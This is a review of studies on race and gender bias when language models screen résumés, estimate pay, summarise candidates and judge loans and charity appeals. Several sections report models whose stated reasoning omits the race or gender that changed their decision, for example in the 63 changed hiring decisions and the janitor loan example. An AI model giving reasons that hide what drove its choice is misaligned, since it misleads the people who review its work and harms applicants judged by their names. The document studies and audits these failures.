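Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 favoured white and men's names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black and women's names, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap on either measure. GPT-5.4-mini's race gap is unlikely to exceed half a point in either direction. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected and then settled towards neutrality as the techniques matured. That may be right for OpenAI, but the pattern doesn't hold across the industry. The newest model in the panel, GLM-5.1 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, has the second-largest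 gap in favour of Black names.

They also report that the two gaps are correlated across models, and take this as a sign that one mechanism shifts both. The correlation depends on GPT-3.5. For the thirteen models with both results, the coefficient calculated from the table is about 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without GPT-3.5 it is −0.07. Among the later models, the size of the gap in favour of Black names does not predict the size of the gender gap. Llama 3.1 8B has by far the largest race gap but an ordinary gender gap, while Claude 3 Haiku has a large gender gap but an ordinary race gap.

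### One model from 2023

Showing a reversal "across model generations" requires testing more than one model from the earlier generation. Gaebler and colleagues tested several others released in 2023, including Claude 2, and found a slight preference for minority applicants. Their test was different, but the result makes it hard to argue that models from that year typically favoured white names.

Gao and colleagues date the one early model, GPT-3.5, to May 2023, but they don't say which of its several versions they used, so even that date is uncertain.

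GPT-3.5's leniency could also help explain its race gap. It accepted 91% of candidates, which in effect means it used a very low pass mark, and the direction of its race gap seemed to change with the pass mark when it rated the teaching applicants. Leniency can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4-mini accepted 78% and showed no gap. But a fairer comparison would make every model accept the same share of candidates.

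Employers can draw only limited conclusions from any of these results because the job details were sparse. A model given only a job title has little basis for judging whether a candidate fits, and the candidate's name may affect its judgment more or less when it has a full list of requirements.

### Models before and after post-training

The fourteen finished models differ in size and training data as well as post-training, so a direct test of the explanation needs base models, which haven't been through post-training. Developers of some open-weight models publish both versions, and several teams have compared them.

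In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) used ten such pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. They generated CVs for 177 occupations from US labour-market statistics and had each model choose between two candidates 70,800 times. Every CV stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status in a block of text, so the study didn't rely on names.

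Post-training made the advantages of Black and female candidates about five times as large. It didn't reverse the direction of the bias, because the base models already slightly favoured these candidates. The base models chose almost at random, and most of the increase came from post-training making them respond far more strongly to everything on the CV, including experience and grades. The table converts the regression coefficients into more familiar terms.

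| | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a Black candidate beats an otherwise identical white one | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Chance that a woman beats an otherwise identical man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Work experience worth as much as being Black | 2.4 months | 2.9 months |
| Work experience worth as much as being a woman | 3.3 months | 3.8 months |

The advantages grew by about a fifth when measured against work experience, and by 10% to 55% against the other qualifications. So post-training made these models favour Black and female candidates more, but by much less than "fivefold" suggests.

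The results differ when names are the only signal of race. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) also tested ten models before and after post-training, all released in 2025 or later. They gave invented applicants for graduate jobs names from the Kline field experiment. Each model chose between two applicants, and the order was swapped to cancel out any preference for whichever was listed first.

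Before post-training, three of the ten models favoured white names, five favoured Black names and two showed no detectable gap. The models therefore had no general bias towards white names for post-training to reverse. Afterwards, none favoured white names, five favoured Black names by 1 to 5 percentage points, and the other five had no clear gap.

On average, post-training raised the chance of choosing a Black-named applicant by 1.5 points relative to a white-named one, but the average shift is close to zero without Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4. Gemma 3 went from favouring white names by 7.1 points to showing almost no gap, and Granite 4 went from favouring them by 6.5 points to favouring Black names by 1.0. Granite 4 is the clearest known case of the reversal that Gao and colleagues propose, but it doesn't show that post-training usually has this effect.

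In both base models, the penalty for a Black name was larger for women than for men. In Granite 4, it was about 12 points for younger women and 2 for younger men. An and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-3.5, which penalised only Black men, so the worst-affected group evidently varies from model to model.

Bone and colleagues found that the base models already favoured women by 2 points on average. Post-training raised that average by 1.1 points, or by 0.5 when Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 is excluded. That model's preference for women rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points. The most consistent effect of post-training was on age, with eight of the ten models becoming less favourable to older applicants.

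### Why stated race and names give different results

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo models after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see at which stage a change happens. Bone and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter base model favoured Black names by 2 points. This preference disappeared after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and it did not return. Wang and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction in the internal activations of a closely related Olmo model. Changing a candidate's stated race from white to Black moved the activations further towards choosing that candidate in the post-trained model than in the base model.

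The two experiments differ in several ways, but an obvious one that may explain their different results is how they signalled race. A line stating that a candidate is Black leaves no doubt about race, and models may have learned in post-training to be careful when race is explicit. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the signal matters. The researchers had Llama 3 70B pair the words "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words, or with objects such as a wallet and a revolver. The base model linked "black" with the negative option 64.1% of the time, and the post-trained version did so 91.4% of the time. With names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained version made the equivalent link 38.5% of the time, below the 50% that random pairing would give.

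Sun and colleagues argue that the post-trained model interpreted the bare words as colours, so whatever it had learned about avoiding racial bias didn't apply, whereas names made it clear that the subject was race. Pairing words is very different from screening applicants, but the experiment shows that the same post-training can increase bias with one signal of race and appear to overcorrect for it with another.

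Post-training may also change a model's decisions without removing the underlying associations. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured stereotypes in more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training. They compared the probabilities a model gave to a stereotyped sentence and to a matched sentence that contradicted the stereotype. In the smallest Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes formed within the first 7% of initial training and then stayed roughly level, including through post-training. The largest model studied had 13 billion parameters, and none of the models had to make a hiring decision.

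For gender, there is better evidence that post-training shifts models in a consistent direction. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had a small Olmo 3 model write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable answers. Differences in the prompt could explain some of the first increase but not the two later ones, since the base model had to continue a text and the later versions received an instruction.

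The example answers used in fine-tuning don't explain the shift. They contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appear in them mainly with men. The base model already made workers female more often than they are in US employment figures, and post-training strengthened this lean towards women, as it did in the hiring experiments.

Post-training can remove or reverse a preference for white names, as it did in Gemma 3 and Granite 4, but most of the models tested had no such preference to begin with. OpenAI has never published the base model of GPT-3.5, so outside researchers can't check whether GPT-3.5's preference for white names came from the original training text or arose during post-training.

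## Bias that appears when real company details are added

Most of the hiring tests so far gave the models little information about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added the kind of text that a company might paste into its own screening request. Models that had treated Black and white applicants almost equally then favoured Black applicants, in one case by almost 12 percentage points. They also favoured women, usually by a smaller margin.

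### A bare request and a realistic one

The researchers took up to 120 real résumés of people working in information technology. They gave each one names and pronouns signalling a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man, and asked models to say "yes" or "no" to an interview. Every request contained one of four instructions against bias:

- a reminder that discriminating by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal
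- an emphatic warning against discriminating in either direction, including in favour of historically disadvantaged groups
- an instruction to look for hidden assumptions and for unnecessary requirements that might exclude protected groups
- a long statement about fairness, with a warning that a model might favour one group even with good intentions

The bare version of the request left out the company. The realistic version stated that Meta was hiring for mid-level technology roles in three West Coast cities, and included the description of Meta's culture from its careers page. The table shows by how many points each model favoured Black applicants over white ones, and women over men, averaged over the four instructions. A minus sign means the model favoured white applicants or men.

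| Model | Race, bare | Race, with Meta text | Gender, bare | Gender, with Meta text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

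(Karvonen and Marks describe Mistral's rise as 2 to 11 points, but their detailed figures average 11.6.)

The three commercial models, at the bottom of the table, favoured Black applicants by roughly 6 to 9 points. GPT-4o is a partial exception to the general pattern because it already favoured women by almost 4 points in the bare test. The race gaps are larger than nearly all those in the fourteen-model comparison, and some would attract a regulator's attention. With the first instruction and the Meta text, Mistral accepted 44.1% of Black applicants and 29.7% of white ones, an impact ratio of 0.67 for white applicants.

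No instruction worked best for every model. The warning against discriminating in either direction held Mistral's race gap to 4 points, while the instruction about hidden assumptions left it at 15. For Gemini, the gap was 11 points with the warning and 5 with the instruction about hidden assumptions. Every request contained one of the four instructions, so the experiment can't show what effect the company text would have without one.

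The Meta text also made the models stricter, which may explain part of the change. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants without it and only 40% with it. A slight preference changes few decisions when nearly everyone passes, so the text may have exposed a preference the models already had.

Strictness doesn't fully explain the bias, though. With the instruction about hidden assumptions and the Meta text, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 82% of applicants, about as many as in the bare test, but its race gap was still 7.5 points.

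### Diversity language in the company text

Meta's page included a section on accessibility and on bringing together people from different backgrounds. Karvonen and Marks suspected that this language, combined with the instructions against bias, led the models to favour Black and female applicants. When they deleted the whole section and tested the three commercial models again, the gaps stayed about the same size.

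The gap was also in the same direction when they used text from General Motors and the software company Palantir. Those two results are weaker evidence about the cause, because both texts contain diversity language. General Motors lists "Be Inclusive" among its expected behaviours, and Palantir's page opens with a wish for people from a wide range of backgrounds. Even the shortened Meta text kept the principle "Serve everyone". Explicit diversity statements don't seem to be necessary for the gap, but nobody has identified which part of a company description is necessary.

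Other wording can have the opposite effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* tested job advertisements with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style". Six open-weight models, acting as recruiters, gave lower scores to candidates labelled Black, Asian American or Hispanic when the advertisement used such phrases. The experiment differs from the Meta test in more than the wording, because it stated each candidate's race outright and used only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that company text will always help Black applicants.

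### Race inferred from a college

Removing names from a résumé may leave other clues to race. To test this, Karvonen and Marks added one line to résumés without names, listing active membership in a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or had mostly white students (Georgetown or Emory). The researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities, Washington and Atlanta.

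With the Meta text, all four open-weight models favoured the applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse. The gap was 7.6 points in both Mistral and Gemma 3 12B, and 2 to 3 points in the other two. These gaps are similar to or smaller than the gaps with names, as one might expect from a single line near the end of a résumé.

A college also signals prestige and academic focus, so a gap between candidates from different colleges can't by itself prove that race was responsible. Karvonen and Marks's best evidence is that most of the gap disappeared when they neutralised the model's internal representation of race. They built this editing method from a separate set of examples.

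Models don't always favour minority applicants when they infer identity from such clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for real jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The models they checked identified ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. Across all 18 models, résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do best. Chinese people are the majority in Singapore, so the models favoured the majority group here, and they also favoured men over women.

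### When models reason before they answer

Karvonen and Marks also asked the commercial models to write one or two sentences of reasoning before the decision. They then added a selectivity rule, telling the models that the job had more than 200 applicants and 10 interview places, and that only candidates in roughly the top 10% should pass. The table again shows the advantage of Black applicants and of women in points. The Meta text was included throughout.

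| Model | Reasoning only: race | Reasoning only: gender | With top-10% rule: race | With top-10% rule: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.4 | −0.2 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Karvonen and Marks conclude that reasoning eliminated the bias until they added the rule. That is true of Gemini, but GPT-4o kept a gap of almost 4 points on both measures. Claude can't be compared directly, because the researchers switched to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet after Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under the rule. The race gap is usually larger than the gender gap, but under the rule the gender gap became clearly larger in GPT-4o and slightly larger in Gemini.

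Strictness may again be part of the explanation. With the Meta text, Gemini accepted 49% of applicants when it answered directly and 87% when it reasoned first. Under the rule it accepted 47%, and the gap came back. So reasoning may have reduced the gap partly by making the model more lenient. (None of the three models obeyed the rule, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 62% of applicants.)

Tan and colleagues also asked the models for two or three sentences of explanation. They found that this didn't consistently make decisions fairer, and that it widened the gaps for some models.

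### The 63 changed decisions

Karvonen and Marks checked whether reading a model's reasoning would expose its bias. When a model that reasoned before answering showed a significant gap, they searched its reasoning for relevant words and had GPT-4o review it as well. Neither method found a response that gave race or gender as a reason.

Claude Sonnet 4, which its developer had trained to reason at length before answering, accepted 39% of applicants when the researchers loosened the selectivity rule to 20 interview places. It favoured Black applicants and women by 10 to 11 percentage points. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the model did not acknowledge either in its reasoning for any of them.

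One of the 63 résumés belonged to a military technology specialist with a degree in electrical engineering. The applicant got an interview under the name Tamika Williams but was rejected under the name Todd Baker. In both cases, the reasoning listed the government background and the unpolished format as concerns. For Williams, it also described the skills as transferable, while for Baker it gave the concerns as decisive. Each response looks sensible by itself, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

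Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, and Karvonen and Marks don't report how often a decision changed when the name stayed the same. But chance can't explain the overall gap of 10 points, and nothing in the written reasoning accounts for it.

### Searching for influences that models don't cite

Karvonen and Marks knew what they were looking for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic method that also finds influences nobody has thought to test. They applied it to hiring, loans and university admissions, and used the résumés from the earlier study for the hiring test. The method has six steps:

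1. Software sorts the applications into 10 groups of similar texts and picks three from each group.
2. A language model reads those 30 applications and suggests features that might sway a biased person, such as gender, seniority or the length of the résumé.
3. A second model writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it.
4. A third model checks whether the two versions differ in anything else that matters. In hiring, 167 of 257 features failed this check. Longer résumés, for example, also contained more achievements.
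5. The model under test judges the original applications. If it cites a feature as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the method drops that feature.
6. The model judges the paired versions, in batches that grow until the evidence is clear or the applications run out. The method looks at the discordant pairs and drops a feature if the model cites it in more than 30% of them. The method then applies McNemar's test to the remaining features.

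The method limits false alarms by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of features. With 80 features, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than once in 1,600 tries. Arcuschin and colleagues call an influence "unverbalized" if it passes this test and the model rarely cites it.

To check the method, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to apply 40 hidden biases and 40 open ones to loan applications. The method found 34 of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

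The next table shows the effects in hiring that models rarely cited. It shows a range where the method tested the same trait in several ways, for example by changing a first name or only a pronoun.

| Model | Advantage for women (points) | Advantage for Black applicants (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | none reported | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | none reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | none reported |
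| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none reported | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

All of these effects have the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks found, but most are smaller. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds because strict tests miss weak effects. Such tests do undercount effects, but the estimated size of an effect that passes is more likely to be too high than too low, because chance has often inflated it.

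Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 3 12B, generating the edited résumés three more times. Signalling that an applicant was Black raised the acceptance rate by 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points. For comparison, adding a willingness to relocate raised it by 2.2 to 3.1 points.

The search also found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted applicants at a rate 4 percentage points higher when their résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, although the job didn't require it. In a follow-up with four other models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. This suggests that the models were responding to ethnicity more than to language skills, but the follow-up used only 200 résumés and none of its results passed the strict threshold.

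### How often models do cite race or gender

In many cases, the table lists "None reported" because the model cited race or gender, which led the method to exclude that trait. In the most general version of the race test, this happened with six of the seven models. Only QwQ-32B showed an effect of race that it rarely cited. Several models also cited gender in at least one version of the gender test.

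Race is excluded if a model cites it in 40% of discordant pairs, because that is over the limit, even though the model's reasoning doesn't cite race in the other 60%. The method also drops most features before it has finished testing whether they affect decisions, so an exclusion is not proof of bias. The model that checks for citations agreed with human reviewers on 84 of 100 responses, and its more common error was to count a passing mention as a reason.

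How an edit signalled race may also matter. Some edits changed only a name, while others added membership in a historically Black fraternity, which a model might be more likely to mention than a name. Karvonen and Marks used only names and pronouns in the 63 cases, which could be one reason they found no mentions.

Models differ in how openly they cite minority status. In the admissions test, Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5% of its ordinary responses and GPT-4.1 in only 6%, although GPT-4.1 still favoured minority applicants by 2.6 points. One of Grok's responses inferred from an applicant's name, Shanice, that she was probably from an underrepresented minority, and counted this in her favour.

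Loan applications showed one of the largest effects that a model rarely mentioned in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants described as ethnic minorities 6 points more often, but cited ethnicity in under 2% of the pairs in which its decisions differed. In one pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude wrote that the income was implausible for a janitor and possibly fraudulent. When it described him as African American, Claude wrote that the same income was strong and approved the loan.

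Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to make it more likely to disclose such influences. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a standard model built from the same base, again on loan applications. They found 99 features that significantly affected QwQ's decisions and excluded 96 because the model cited them. For the standard model, they found 107 and excluded 104. That left three rarely mentioned influences for each model, including the applicant's race or ethnicity in both cases.

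## Salary estimates and candidate summaries

A model can prefer women when choosing whom to interview and still suggest higher pay for men. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B and found that the groups they favoured in hiring differed from those they favoured in pay.

In one task, the models picked one of eight names for a job, with one name for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. The instructions described the candidates as similar in education and experience. In the other task, the models read one person's biography and recommended a salary. The researchers removed signs of gender from 560 biographies and paired each biography with 320 first names. The table gives some results for GPT-3.5, counting only statistically significant pay differences.

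| Group | Chosen most often (of 40 jobs) | Lower pay than white men (of 28 jobs) | Higher pay than white men (of 28 jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 28 | 19 | 0 |
| Black women | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Black men | 1 | 1 | 16 |

GPT-3.5 chose white women for most jobs and rarely chose Black men, yet it often offered Black men higher salaries than white men and never offered white women significantly more than white men. The pay differences were small. With identical biographies, salary offers for women's names were at most 1.8% lower than for men's in any occupation, and the widest gaps between race and gender groups were about 5%. The hiring task probably exaggerated the models' preferences, because they had to choose among eight names with no other information about the candidates.

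### Three questions about the same applicant

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) made a fairer comparison by using the same 120 real résumés for every question. They signalled gender with typical men's and women's names or with pronouns after a neutral name. In separate requests, they asked the models how qualified the candidate was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire the candidate given limited places, and how much to offer someone the company was excited to hire.

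The seven models hired women 14.46% more often than men with the same résumés. At that rate, a model that hired 50 of 100 men would hire about 57 of 100 women. The models also usually rated women as more qualified, yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower salaries on average. The gap was under 3 cents per dollar across all industries. The largest gap was 11 cents, in Mistral's offers to consultants.

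The overall preference for hiring women was not consistent across models. With gendered names and the plain instructions, only two of the six models tested showed a statistically significant hiring gap, but five did when the instructions included a company statement about diversity.

Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may overcompensate when a question carries an obvious risk of bias. That might explain why the pay gap remained, since a slightly low offer looks harmless by itself. However, the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The study grew out of a 2024 master's thesis, and its models date from 2023 and early 2024.

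### Pay estimates for twelve versions of a résumé

Keita and colleagues tested salary estimates on many more résumés in November 2026. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills were the same in all twelve.

Each model read every version in two roles. One was a regular recruiter who relied on intuition under time pressure and had no training in avoiding bias. The other was a senior HR expert with a standard method and fairness training. The table shows how much higher the average salary estimate was for the male versions.

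| Model | Regular recruiter | Senior HR expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | 2.6% |

The models estimated higher salaries for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The senior role narrowed this gap significantly only in GPT-3.5, by $321. All five models first appeared in 2023 or 2024, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, so the results may not apply to current systems.

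Each model was asked to "predict" the candidate's salary. Women earn less than men on average, so a model could predict lower salaries for them just by forecasting pay accurately. An employer who used the forecast to set an offer would still offer women less. Gerszberg and colleagues asked for an offer instead of a forecast, and most of the models they tested also offered women less.

Racial differences in pay varied more from model to model. In the regular recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5, and none were for Llama. The comparisons are hard to interpret because each group's résumés ended with different memberships and activities. The Black versions mentioned the National Society of Black Engineers and volunteering in science and technology, while the white versions mentioned a university alumni network. A model might reasonably treat the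 engineering society as a professional credential.

### How much of the pay gap comes from the name

The male and female versions differed in more than gender. A male version might describe the candidate as "decisive", a "senior manager" and, according to colleagues, "confident, ambitious, and result-oriented". The matching female version might instead use "empathetic", "people manager" and "caring, supportive, pleasant, and empathetic". The main experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the candidate's gender from the effect of these descriptions.

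Keita and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up with 300 résumés, using Black and white versions and the four models still available. They combined each name line (the name, title and pronouns) with each set of descriptions. This gave four salary estimates:

- MM: male name line, male description
- MF: male name line, female description
- FM: female name line, male description
- FF: female name line, female description

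The effect of each part is its average effect with the other part held fixed:

Name line = [(MM − FM) + (MF − FF)] / 2

Description = [(MM − MF) + (FM − FF)] / 2

The two effects add up to MM − FF, the gap that the main experiment measured. For DeepSeek as the regular recruiter, the name line added 1.47% and the description 1.03%, so the name line accounted for 59% of the 2.50% gap. The next table gives both effects for every model, with brackets around those too small to distinguish from chance.

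| Model | Recruiter: name line | Recruiter: description | Senior expert: name line | Senior expert: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | (−0.41%) | +1.03% | (−0.19%) | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.47% | +1.03% | (+0.45%) | +1.51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral 7B | +1.19% | +2.48% | (+0.47%) | +2.85% |

The male description raised the estimate in all eight cases, but the male name line had a detectable effect in only four. In those four, the name line accounted for 32% of the gap in Mistral, 36% and 54% in Llama, and 59% in DeepSeek. Its average share across all eight cases was about 30%, so the four cases alone overstate its importance.

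Gendered adjectives alone don't explain the rest either. Some male versions described the candidate as a "board committee chair", which sounds more senior than "team lead", a phrase that appeared only in female versions. The follow-up changed the adjectives and these phrases together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B both slightly favoured women in the fourteen-model hiring test. A man's name line had no detectable effect on GPT-4o-mini's pay estimates, so its pay gap doesn't contradict that result. The name line raised Llama's estimates by 1.3% to 2.0%. Llama 3.1 8B is therefore the clearest case of a model that favours women for interviews and men for pay, although the two teams used different résumés.

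### Suggested jobs and written recommendations

Keita and colleagues collected lists of suitable jobs for male and female versions of résumés. The lists often differed a lot between the two versions, but so did lists for the same résumé submitted twice. In a small test of GPT-4o-mini, lists for men and women overlapped about as much as two answers to an identical request. The models put a managerial job first 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men, which could be because the male descriptions contained phrases such as "senior manager".

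The written recommendations used warmer adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men. This was mostly repetition of words the researchers had put in the résumés. When the follow-up held the descriptions fixed, the name line had a detectable effect on only one of 16 measurements of warmth and assertiveness, making the man's recommendation less assertive. In the same experiment, the name line had a detectable effect on pay in half the cases.

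### Summaries that differ by race

A recruiter may read only a model's summary of an application, so a change in the summary could matter even if the model makes no decisions. In *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had GPT-4o, Command-R and Mixtral 8x7B summarise résumés with names associated with Black and white men and women. They report racial differences in about 10% of summaries and gender differences in 1%.

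Like Wilson and Caliskan's percentages, those figures are shares of statistical tests. The researchers scored each summary on five measures: reading ease, reading time, positive or negative tone, subjectivity, and how favourably it portrayed the person. For each measure and each type of summary, they tested whether the average score changed with the name. The change was significant in about 10% of the race tests.

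The published version, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers six models and gives higher figures, up to 20% for race and 3% for gender. These are maximums, while the earlier figures were averages, and the published version also uses a less strict correction for running many tests. There were 80 race tests per model, so 20% would mean 16 significant results. Seshadri and colleagues write that, in the worst case, summaries would portray roughly 20% of candidates less favourably. The tests can't show that, because they compare averages, not individual candidates, and a significant result can be a change in either direction.

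The team asked six HR professionals to choose between pairs of summaries, to check whether the five measures matter to readers. The summaries in each pair were made to differ, for example in whether they gave figures for the candidate's achievements. Most of the professionals had a preference, though not always the same one, and the measures detected the differences between the summaries. This is some evidence that the measures capture differences recruiters notice. It doesn't show that the changes caused by names were large enough to affect a decision.

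### Stable facts, varying praise

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, examined which part of a summary changes with the candidate's name. They created 1,073 fictional résumés from standard US occupation descriptions, matched them with real job postings, and gave each résumé eight names covering two genders and four racial groups. Four models wrote 982,656 summaries. Each summary had three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth that assessed the candidate's fit for the job.

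The factual sentences stayed accurate and changed little with the name. The average tone of the summaries was also almost identical across groups. The fourth sentence varied more, mainly in a small share of extreme cases. One measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, was how far this sentence presented the candidate as someone who takes charge. For one application to be a chief executive, Llama's sentence scored 0.08 under an Asian woman's name and 0.90 under a Black man's name, though a human reader might barely notice the difference in wording. The first sentence mentioned "the ability to direct staff", and the second mentioned "staff management" and "fiscal accountability".

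The researchers therefore tested whether such changes affect a later decision. GPT-4o mini and Gemma rated each candidate's fit from 1 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark. If *k* of a candidate's eight versions pass, *k*(8 − *k*) of the 28 possible pairs of names get different decisions. With six passes, for example, this is 6 × 2 = 12 pairs, or 43%. The table gives the average share of pairs with different decisions for summaries written by Gemma.

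| What the judge read | GPT-4o mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Decisions changed most often when the judge saw only the fourth sentence. A recruiter would normally see the whole summary, and GPT-4o mini's judgments were slightly more stable when it read the whole summary than when it read the résumé. But the fourth sentence could still matter when the judge also saw the facts. Among the 10% of cases in which that sentence varied most, 15.2% had fit scores at least two points apart when the judge read the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when it read the résumé.

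### Differences that cancel out

When the judges read the résumés, they consistently scored some racial and gender groups higher than others. When GPT-4o mini read only the fourth sentence, the group averages were level, even though individual decisions changed more often. Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability, and an audit that compares groups would miss it.

Suppose a program judges each of 1,000 applications twice, once with a white name and once with a Black name. It accepts only the white-named version of 50 applications and only the Black-named version of another 50. The name changes the decision for 100 applicants, but the callback gap is zero and the impact ratio is 1, so the program looks fair by both measures. An applicant who loses an interview because of their name is not compensated when another applicant gains one.

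Much of the instability isn't specific to names. The researchers ran every request twice with the same name, and in 72% to 88% of the cases with extreme differences between names, the two runs also differed extremely. A new name was one of several things that could change the results for those applications.

If the variation is random, an applicant who does badly at one company may do well at the next, even if both use the same model. A stable reaction to a particular name could follow the applicant to every employer that uses that model. The decision is arbitrary in both cases. Nghiem and colleagues cite Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that systematic arbitrary exclusion does harm even when no group is consistently worse off. They also suggest running each request twice, which would flag roughly three-quarters of the high-risk cases for human review without anyone needing to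 know the applicant's race.

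## How the design of a test changes its result

Researchers testing the same model have found biases in opposite directions. This may be because they posed the question differently, for example by having the model rate applicants one at a time or compare several in a single prompt. Lukk (2026) proposed this explanation in *FairFund-Bench* after giving the same models the same material in different forms. The material was requests for charity, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for hiring.

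### Rating one at a time and ranking side by side

Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real GoFundMe campaigns, then made 600 versions by adding names associated with two genders and four racial groups. Fourteen models rated the priority of single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in a group.

When rating claimants, the models favoured every minority group, giving Black claimants 0.09 points more than white ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When ranking, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places below white ones, equivalent to a drop of one place in one group out of fifteen. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places lower, which could be chance, and Black claimants lost their advantage but did about as well as white ones. Lukk concludes that the form of a test can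 change the direction of the bias, but the results clearly support this only for Asian claimants.

Lukk also varied how obvious the test was. In the transparent version, the appeals in a group were identical except for the names. In the disguised version, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated the stories so that they balanced out across racial groups. The median model split the money equally in every transparent group that varied race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average racial gap was $36 in the transparent version and $121 in the disguised one. Some of that increase is probably noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so chance differences added up instead of cancelling out. Equal splits contain no such differences, so noise affected the transparent version less.

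### The same question in hiring, lending and medical triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also appears in decisions that regulators watch. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: the open-weight Qwen3.5 397B and Kimi K3, plus Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The main material was 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, each under the same 40 names Lukk had used.

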